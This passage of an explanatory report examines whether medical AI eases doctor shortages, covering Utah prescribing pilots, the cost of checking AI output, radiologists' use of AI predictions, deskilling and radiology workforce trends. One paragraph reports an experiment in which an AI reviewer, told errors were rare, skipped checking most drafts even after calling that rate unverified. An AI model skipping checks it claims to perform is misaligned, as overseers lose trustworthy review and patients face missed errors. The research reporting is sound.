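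Doctors have objected to the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but it later set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that critics also worry the pilot could weaken the relationship between patients and their doctors.

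ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which an app from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions of creams and gels for adults with acne that isn't severe. The app uses photographs of the face and a set of questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. It also hopes to leave dermatologists more time for complex cases, but that will happen only if the app's patients would otherwise have gone to a dermatologist. Its co-founder presents the app as care for people who might otherwise go without, and treating them would not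 save doctors any time.

### General diagnostic systems

Each of these tools answers one narrow question, such as whether a retina shows signs of damage. Other systems try to work out what is wrong with any patient. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a case, then asks questions and chooses tests until it settles on a diagnosis.

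In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). However, a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists who can consult each other.

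The result is weak evidence of how many patients the system could handle without a doctor. Every case in a test like this has a difficult diagnosis, so the test resembles a measure of sensitivity. In ordinary practice, most patients have something that is common or gets better by itself, and the 820 people in the first example can go home only if the tool recognises them. A system that looked for a rare disease in each of them would order many unnecessary tests. Difficult cases also take up a small share of most doctors' time, so solving them faster would free little of it.

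The simulation also gives the system accurate answers, while real patients forget details, describe them badly or leave them out. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots did far worse when ordinary people had to describe the scenario to them.

The studies in live care tested general language models in supporting roles. A clinician saw every patient in the trials of PreA in China and AI Consult in Kenya, and in the study in Nigeria, so none shows what happens when a model diagnoses alone.

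Doctronic's system is also used more generally outside the Utah pilot, and the company compared its treatment plans with physicians' plans in 500 urgent care cases. The plans matched in 99.2% of cases, which Utah officials say helped them decide to approve the pilot, according to Medical Economics (2026). In the pilot, the software only had to decide whether to renew an existing prescription, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of its renewals. The two figures measure different things, but the earlier comparison was a poor predictor of how often doctors would want to intervene.

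## What it costs to check the tool, and what checking misses

The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah wanted more information on about one in twelve of them. This kind of review catches errors, but it takes time, and if it takes too long the doctor might as well do the work herself.

### When checking saves time

A tool whose work a doctor checks saves time only if

checking time + chance of an error × time to redo the work < time to do it unaided

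Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes to write a report, and software now drafts it for her. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Draft that saves time | Draft that loses time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the draft | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Chance that she has to redo it | 20% | 40% |
| Time to redo it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average total | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |

The drafts in the right-hand column are good enough 60% of the time, but they still add a minute per report to her work on average, because checking each one takes 70% as long as writing the report unaided. When redoing a bad draft takes as long as starting from scratch, the tool saves time only if checking takes a smaller share of the unaided time than the share of drafts that are good enough.

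*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks such as legal and financial work, used measured times to estimate whether trying a model first saves time. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a finished piece of work. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in 12.5%. If an expert tries the model once and redoes everything that falls short, a task takes about 360 minutes with GPT-5, 44 fewer than without it, and about 464 minutes with GPT-4o, 60 more.

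These models are now old, and none of the work involved seeing patients. The calculation also understates the benefit of using the models, because it counts a draft as a failure whenever the expert's own version was better, even though experts can often repair a draft without starting again.

Doctors may also lose time when they use AI to draft messages to patients. ICT&health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026) describes a Dartmouth study of nearly 146,000 messages between patients and their GPs, and reports that correcting an AI draft often takes a doctor longer than writing the reply. For a 32-year-old woman on antacids with persistent nausea, the AI suggested a change of diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. Drafts from models trained on a doctor's own past replies needed 26% fewer corrections. In the losing example above, redoing 26% fewer reports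 would bring the radiologist back to ten minutes, so she would just break even. However, the Dartmouth researchers mainly compared the texts, and it is still unclear how much time better drafts would save.

Reading scans is harder to speed up than written work. To check that a chest X-ray is normal, a radiologist has to look at the X-ray, which is the job the software was supposed to take over. Checking then takes nearly as long as reading the X-ray unaided, so even a flawless tool saves almost no time.

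### How much checking is enough

The condition above assumes that the doctor finds every error. In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) argues that minutes saved by AI mean little without a count of the errors that get through. He proposes dividing the minutes saved by the number of those errors. If skipping a check saves one minute per scan and lets through one extra missed diagnosis per 1,000 scans, the hospital gains 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each extra missed diagnosis. Skipping the check saves time overall only if correcting a missed diagnosis takes less time than that, and this calculation leaves out the harm to the patient.

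Lijo also works out how long it makes sense to check a draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. The first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, which saves 590 minutes. That minute is worth spending only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At 1%, it saves 1% × 1/5 × 590, or about 1.2 minutes on average, and at 0.5% it saves about 0.6 minutes.

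Above a certain error rate, a better tool makes the work faster but not safer. In this model, the best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the checker spends less time checking as the tool improves. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how people search for errors, and nobody has yet tested it on doctors.

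A tool needs a lot of checking before the checks can safely stop. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, somebody has to check 352 drafts in a row and find no error. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the error rate has to be below about 0.08%, and confirming that takes about 3,600 drafts. Utah's first phase covers 250 patients. If the doctors raised no objections, that would show only that the error rate was below about 1.2%.

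### How radiologists use an AI's prediction

A check is also only as good as the judgement of the person doing it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own reading. The figures here come from the August 2026 revision.

The experiment included 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. For each possible medical condition, such as an opacity in the lung, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and decided whether the patient needed follow-up. The researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced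 chest radiologists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. When they could see its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but on average became no more accurate. They also took about 4% longer, or some seven seconds on a reading of just under three minutes. They did become more accurate when they could see the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

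The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Extra information should never make a perfectly rational reader worse, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists used the AI and found two. One was that they gave it too little weight. When evidence from the AI should have doubled their estimate of the odds of disease, they raised it by only about a fifth.

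The other mistake was that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40% may learn that the AI also says 40%. She takes this as independent confirmation, but she is largely counting the same shadow twice. According to the researchers' model, this double counting makes readers perform worse, while giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value.

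With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved, but later work has not found an easy way to predict which ones. A 2024 reanalysis found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would improve, though a 2026 study found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically. The algorithm dates from 2019, and radiologists might trust a better one more.

Doctors have also been slower with a language model. Lijo cites a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI help took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5 percentage points higher on reasoning. In the first Penda study, too, visits got longer and the notes got better.

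### Automation bias

Agarwal and colleagues measured automation bias by estimating how much weight each radiologist gave to the AI's evidence and to her own. A perfectly rational radiologist would give both a weight of 1, and one with automation bias would give the AI's evidence more weight than her own. The average radiologist gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and her own 0.88. This is the opposite of automation bias, and the researchers call it automation neglect. Some radiologists relied on the AI much more than others.

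People can rely too much on AI when it is fluent and usually right. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a business problem they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

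The consultants saved 7 to 12 minutes but gave many more wrong answers. They saved about 48 minutes for each extra wrong answer, which would not be worth it if the wrong answer were a missed cancer. The consultants may have checked little because mistakes had few consequences for them, and doctors with a patient in front of them might behave differently.

The evidence in medicine is thinner. A mammogram experiment cited in the Polish colonoscopy study below found that readers detected less when they expected computer support. The "normal" tags in the German screening study may have had the same effect. Gong and colleagues note that none of the 21 studies in their review measured automation bias with a validated instrument, and none measured verification burden, their term for the mental effort of supervising a machine's output. They expect this effort to be tiring, because people are poor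 at watching for rare errors over long periods, and well-written text is easy to accept.

### Does using AI wear down the skill to check it?

A doctor who checks a tool must be able to notice when it is wrong, and some researchers worry that regular use of the tool erodes that skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

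In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They looked only at examinations done without the software, comparing 795 from the three months before it was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

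Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4%. The drop was statistically significant, including after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with and without the software would have shown a gain of about three percentage points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such comparisons may have inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials.

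The study design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed from the earlier patients. The centres did 74% more examinations in the second period than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. The rate fell most at the centre where it had been highest at the start (39.7%), as would happen if an unusually good spell had ended by itself. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

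A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
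|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. However, the two studies tested slightly different situations, since the Polish doctors switched between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. If so, doctors at a hospital that keeps the software would still have weaker skills on days when it fails.

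The Norwegian result is also imprecise. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%, and the lower end of that range overlaps with the Polish estimate. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the software was removed. A three-year Japanese study found that detection without software held steady, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes as reassuring, but doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI and found only the Polish study, so the risk is plausible but far from established.

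### Who must check, and who is liable

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Most diagnostic software that needs an outside body's certificate as a medical device counts as high-risk. Under Article 14, those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

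The Act does not require a doctor to approve each result. A hospital could in principle comply by monitoring the system and stepping in when something goes wrong, so Article 14 alone does not rule out autonomous reading.

In the United States, the answer depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions:

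1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

An LLM adviser could meet all four conditions, while an image reader fails the first and needs the FDA's authorisation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition and accepted software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The fourth condition is that a doctor can check the advice, but she decides whether to do so. The FDA can also authorise a tool that works without a doctor, as it did with the eye-screening system IDx-DR, but Agarwal and colleagues note that approved tools typically play a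 supporting role.

Liability gives doctors a stronger reason to check than these rules do. American patients who are harmed can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, and the court then considers whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Having relied on the software is a weak defence for a doctor whose job was to review it. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and lets patients claim against the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Each country's law still governs the liability of doctors and hospitals.

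A doctor who is responsible for every result has good reason to repeat the whole task, and checking the tool then takes nearly as long as working without it. The radiology experiment can't show how strong this effect is, because it used past cases and nobody could sue.

### How a duty to review limits the saving

If a doctor must review every result, the most a tool can free is

task share × (1 − checking time / unaided time)

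and it frees that much only if it never makes a mistake. Langlotz's figures put performing and interpreting scans at two-thirds of a radiologist's time. If reviewing the AI's reading takes 80% as long as reading the scan herself, a perfect tool frees 13% of her time. If it takes half as long, it frees 33%.

GPT-5 completed the GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but Lijo calculates that an expert who reviews all of its output can work at most 3.6 times as fast as before. An instant model would raise that limit to only 3.7. Patwardhan and colleagues put the actual speed-up at between 1.1 and 1.4 times.

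### Safeguard or formality?

The argument for review is that doctors have knowledge the software lacks. Radiologists in the experiment made better use of the clinical history, and they outperformed the AI when its prediction was uncertain. In LungIMPACT, human reporters flagged some lung cancer patients whose X-rays the software had not flagged. Review is also a hospital's only source of figures on how often the tool is wrong.

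The argument against relying on doctors' reviews is that many change nothing or change the wrong things. Most of the discrepancy reviews in LungIMPACT led to no action, and clinical officers in Kenya fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts. Radiologists given a better-than-average AI did no better than without it. A hospital that cites doctors' reviews as a safeguard may therefore catch few errors, while the doctor takes the blame for those she misses.

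Reminding people to be careful may not be enough, though Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked company figures drafted by another model, 30% of which contained a planted error. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it checked every draft and let no error through. When he told it 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with an error. He then added an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

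Doctors could instead review only the cases where their reading helps. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate which X-rays should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Very few belonged in the last group. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, a radiologist needed to look at only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. This division led to fewer errors than radiologists working alone and saved about $4.90 of the $10 cost of each reading. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and Topol have since urged imaging departments to divide the work this way (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

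The calculation covers one condition at a time, and no hospital in the experiment worked this way. Radiologists who receive only the difficult half may read more slowly, and trainees would lose the easy cases that teach them what normal looks like. The hospital would also have to accept that no doctor had seen the other half, and decide who is responsible for mistakes in it.

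## What happens to the time that is saved

When a tool saves time even after a doctor has checked its work, somebody has to decide how to use that time, and only some uses ease a shortage.

### Five uses for a free half-hour

If software saves a GP half an hour a day, she could see two or three more patients, spend longer with the ones she already has, catch up on letters and test results, or go home earlier. Her employer could also leave a vacant post unfilled because the remaining doctors can cover it.

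Saved time shortens the queue directly only if doctors use it for extra appointments. Longer visits may improve care for the same number of people. Rest adds no appointments at first, but a doctor who gets home on time may stay in the job longer. If an employer uses the saved time to leave a post unfilled, it saves money, but this eases a shortage only if the doctor who would have taken the post works somewhere else that needs her.

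In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, American clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 13 minutes less in the electronic record per eight scheduled hours and completed about half a visit more per week. A clinician with 20 scheduled hours a week would save about 34 minutes, and half of a 20-minute visit would take up ten of those minutes. Time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly, so the rest probably went into the working day, perhaps into longer conversations with patients.

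Other duties can easily take up the time that AI saves. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every British radiology department, the average consultant spends 48% of their time reporting scans. Another 16%, or 6.4 hours a week, goes to meetings where specialists discuss patients' treatment, up from about four hours in 2015. A tool that cut reporting time by a tenth would free about two hours a week, which is less than the increase in meeting time since 2015.

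### What doctors say they do with the time

Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that British GPs in focus groups said they used the time AI saved them mainly for rest and self-care, including working less overtime. The researchers warn policymakers, who hope for more appointments, that some of the time will go to reducing overtime instead. The focus groups accompanied a survey of 2,108 GPs, 28% of whom used AI in their clinical work, but focus groups can't show how common these uses of saved time are among all GPs.

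The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, surveyed more than 4,600 of them for its 2026 workplace report. More than a quarter reported improvements that had helped them provide good care in the past year, according to *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026). AI and better patient information systems were among the most common examples, but many of these doctors were referring to Northern Ireland's new electronic patient record. At least once a week, 41% of all doctors and 60% of GPs found it difficult to provide the care they would like, and overall satisfaction fell in 2025.

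Doximity, an American online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, surveyed 3,151 physicians. Its headline figure of 94% combines physicians who use AI with those who are only interested in it. Many physicians reported gains in efficiency and job satisfaction.

These are all doctors' own accounts, which can be unreliable, as the computer logs at NYU Langone suggested.

### How payment affects the choice

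Under fee-for-service, doctors and hospitals receive a fee for each visit or scan, so they can earn more by using saved time to provide more of them. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses to price doctors' work. The difference was worth about $3,044 per physician per year. Mass General Brigham reports that the gain in Rotenstein and colleagues' study was $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. RVUs can rise because doctors see more patients, or because fuller notes justify a higher charge for the same care.

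Fees also give doctors a reason to resist tools that take over billable work. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models this mathematically. Suppose a radiologist earns $20 per report after costs. Software that takes measurements for her saves $10 worth of her time on each report, so she supports it. If a better version writes the whole report without her, she loses the $20. Even if her practice runs the software and keeps the $10 saving, she is $10 worse off, so she opposes it.

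In the model, doctors' influence on policy slows the adoption of autonomous AI, even though its value to patients keeps rising. If doctors can also influence how much human review the rules require, patients pay for more reviews than benefit them. The model is theoretical, and Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know anyone's motives. American radiology societies told the FDA in 2020 that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a doctor's confirmation. That fits the model, but the reason the societies gave was that the AI's performance may be uncertain or vary between hospitals.

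Most of American breast radiologists' pay now depends on relative value units (RVUs). Wendie Berg, a physician interviewed on a radiology podcast, expects "dramatic shifts in compensation" if AI starts to read mammograms alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026).

Salaried doctors lose no fee when software takes over a reading. Danish hospital doctors, for example, earn by the hour. They have less reason to resist the software, but also less reason to fill the free time with more scans, so the outcome depends more on what managers ask of them. An organisation that receives a fixed sum per patient has the opposite incentive to a fee-for-service practice, because every review takes up a doctor's time and earns nothing. Fooken and colleagues therefore expect it to do too few reviews.

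In Britain's National Health Service, waiting lists rather than prices limit how much care people get. Freeing an hour of staff time may still not shorten the wait, even though the next patient is already waiting. Hospital staff report only 62% of CT scans within their contracted hours. Outside companies report another 28%, and staff do the remaining 10% as paid overtime. A hospital could use the free hour to report some of the scans it now sends out, which would save money but would not increase the number of scans reported.

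### When faster reading brings more scans

Faster or cheaper diagnosis can also lead doctors to order more tests. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use cancels the saving. Suppose a department reads 100 scans a day at ten minutes each, which takes 1,000 minutes, and software cuts the reading time by 20%, to eight minutes. If the number of scans rises by 25%, to 125 a day, reading them still takes 1,000 minutes. Twenty-five more patients get a scan each day, but the radiologists save no time.

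In general, if r is the cut in reading time and g is the growth in the number of scans,

new reading time = old reading time × (1 − r) × (1 + g)

and growth of r / (1 − r) cancels the saving. The table applies this to the 20% in the example and to Langlotz's low, central and high five-year estimates for radiologists' hours (14%, 33% and 49%). The last column assumes that hours grow in step with the number of scans, and that scans double every ten years, which means 41% growth in five.

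| Cut in time per scan | Growth in scans that cancels it | Change in total hours after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | 22% more |
| 20% | 25% | 13% more |
| 33% | 49% | 5% fewer |
| 49% | 96% | 28% fewer |

According to Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?*, Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset the savings. He points out that the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in the past decade. But if scans keep increasing at that rate, his own central estimate would leave radiologists with slightly less work.

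Slower growth in scans would leave radiologists with less work. The American College of Radiology cites projections to 2055 in which MRI scans grow by 17% and CT scans by 25%. If AI cut hours per scan by 33% and scans grew by only 25%, radiologists would need 16% fewer hours. In Britain, however, complex scans have been growing by 5.9% a year, which adds up to 25% in four years.

Some of this growth comes from ageing populations and medical guidelines that call for more scans, not from faster reading. The best precedent for growth caused by speed is the switch from film to digital images, described in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had gone home. Between 2000 and 2008, the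 number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, far more than an increase in doctor visits could explain. Scanners also became faster in those years, so digital reading was only part of the cause.

The evidence on AI is less clear. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American health system that introduced AI from 2019. The number of scans rose by 16%, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month.

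That doesn't mean radiologists became twice as productive. If total scans rose by only 16% while each radiologist read almost twice as many, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading this kind of scan, and the others may have moved to different work. The 3.6 hours also include waiting, so they are a poor measure of reading time. The study had no comparison group to show how many scans doctors would have ordered without AI.

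### Findings that create work

More scans also mean more findings, and some of them take up doctors' time without helping the patient. These can be incidental findings, which are unexpected and unrelated to the reason for the scan, or overdiagnoses, which are real diseases that would never have harmed the patient, such as some of the in situ breast cancers described earlier. In the department that went from 100 scans to 125, suppose one extra scan in ten shows something that needs a 20-minute appointment. The radiologists' total stays at 1,000 minutes, but other doctors have 50 more minutes of work a day.

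LungIMPACT's reviewers wanted GPs to follow up 3,077 incidental findings, which would take more than 500 hours at ten minutes each. In Norwegian breast screening, extra recalls could cancel the whole saving from using one fewer reader.

The clearest warning comes from an earlier generation of mammography software, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist. From 2001, Medicare paid about $7 more for a screening mammogram if the radiologist used it, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018.

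Today's software is better, and in the Swedish trial it added hardly any false alarms. But *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes Langlotz as saying that detection and triage tools can still slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which findings are real.

Some of the scans were unnecessary. The number of CT scans ordered by English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per head stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists worries that doctors order scans instead of examining the patient or asking a senior colleague. The ACR Bulletin, the American College of Radiology's magazine, warns that filling the staffing gap with AI would not reduce unnecessary imaging. Ordering 10% fewer scans frees as much of a radiologist's time as reading every scan in 10% less time, and it creates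 no new findings to follow up.

### Radiology as a test case

Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with FDA approval, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. If AI were already replacing doctors, the effect should appear in radiology first.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 38,306 in 2022, up 12% since 2010 | 4,396 full-time consultant posts filled in 2025, up 4.3% in a year |
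| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.5 | 10.3, including trainees |
| Growth in scans | Caseloads up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Complex scans up 9% in the latest year (England) |
| Sign of shortage | 7,469 job adverts in May 2026 | 2,313 consultants too few, a 32% shortfall |

The American staff numbers come from AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and the caseloads and job adverts come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. About a fifth of the adverts had been open for more than 60 days. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, though the survey included only about 177 of them.

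American job adverts show that employers have money to hire, and rising pay suggests that they are competing for too few people. The British shortfall is instead an estimate of how many more consultants safe care requires. In the same year, 38% of British radiology departments had a hiring freeze, twice as many as the year before. Britain also spent £362 million on outside reporting, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 consultants.

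In Britain, complex scans have grown by 5.9% a year over the past five years and consultant numbers by 3.9%, so each consultant now has about 10% more complex scans. AI would have to cut the time per scan by about 9% to keep each consultant's workload where it was.

So far, most departments haven't noticed a saving. AI is used in 75% of departments, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. Among those that use it to interpret images, 13% report less work, 15% more and 73% no change. Report drafting is rated best, with 24% reporting less work, but only 11% of departments use it. These are clinical directors' impressions, and some of the tools were new.

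### Why radiologists' jobs have kept growing

Works in Progress gives three explanations: AI models do worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept AI that works alone, and reading scans is only a small part of the job. Estimates of that part vary. A 2012 study of three hospitals put reading at 36% of radiologists' time, and the British census puts reporting at 48%. Langlotz's figure of two-thirds also includes performing scans.

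Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Under these conditions, a hospital that uses AI still needs a radiologist to read every scan.

The number of radiologists also depends on how many are trained and how many leave. American residency positions rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, but training takes years, and the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Headcount would therefore have grown slowly with or without AI, so pay and vacancies are better signs of demand than headcount.

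The British ratings suggest that AI has not yet saved radiologists much time. If so, the past decade is weak evidence of what will happen when the tools do save time, though people often cite radiology as proof that demand uses up whatever time AI saves.

### Is substitution only delayed?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years and that hospitals should stop training them. He has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI. He may have been wrong mainly about the timing, because most tools in the years since looked for a single condition and a doctor still had to read every scan. Software that drafts whole reports or clears normal scans on its own would change both.

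In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), Beger, Korchi and Agten each describe the job in 2035, and all expect AI to handle much more of the routine reading. Korchi, a radiologist, thinks AI will create enough new demand for the profession to grow. Beger, who works for the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with harder jobs, because each can read more scans. Agten, also a radiologist, expects a split between a few well-paid specialists, radiologists who perform procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI output for much lower pay. These are informed opinions, and the three disagree mostly about economics rather than what AI will be able to do.

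Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that New York's public hospital system, the largest in the United States, could soon replace some of its radiologists with AI.

The Chinese company iKang, which runs more than 150 medical check-up centres, has already cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year, according to Gong, Li and Liu (2026) in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. AI now reads each image first and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the whole image. The company also moved most of the reading from its branches to 16 regional centres. It kept mainly its more experienced radiologists and gave them higher salaries and bonuses for extra reading.

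Each radiologist now reads 50,000 images a year, two and a half times the previous 20,000. iKang estimates that AI halved reading time, which by itself would double the number. The rest of the increase probably came from pooling the work and from the bonuses. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has independently tested whether accuracy fell.

iKang's circumstances also made it easy to turn saved time into fewer posts. Most of its customers come through employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff, so faster reading doesn't bring in more scans. The company pays for the first specialist visit when it flags a problem, which gives it a reason to avoid false alarms. It also refused to pay radiologists extra for suspicious findings, because that could lead to overdiagnosis. Gong and colleagues don't report what happened to the 240 radiologists who left. If they now work in hospitals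 that were short of radiologists, the software has eased a shortage, but otherwise it has mainly cut iKang's costs.

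## Doctor-to-population ratios and where the tools are used

Software can save doctors' time only where there are doctors, so its effect on a shortage depends partly on how many a country has. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), a Global Burden of Disease analysis. The average for the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries is 3.9, about 13 times as high, according to the OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025).

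### How many doctors are missing

*Health and care workforce* (WHO, 2024) projects a shortage of 11.1 million health workers by 2030, down from a shortage of 14.7 million in 2023. The figure covers nurses, midwives and many other occupations besides doctors. Just over half of the 2030 shortage is in the African region. In 2016 WHO projected a 2030 shortage of 18 million, and in 2022 it projected 10.2 million. Better data, rather than new staff, may explain part of the recent fall in the measured shortage.

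WHO does not break the 11.1 million down by occupation, but it did break down the 2013 shortage in *Health workforce requirements for universal health coverage and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2016). Doctors then accounted for almost 2.6 million of a shortage of 17.4 million, or 15%. If their share is the same in 2030, the world will be about 1.7 million doctors short.

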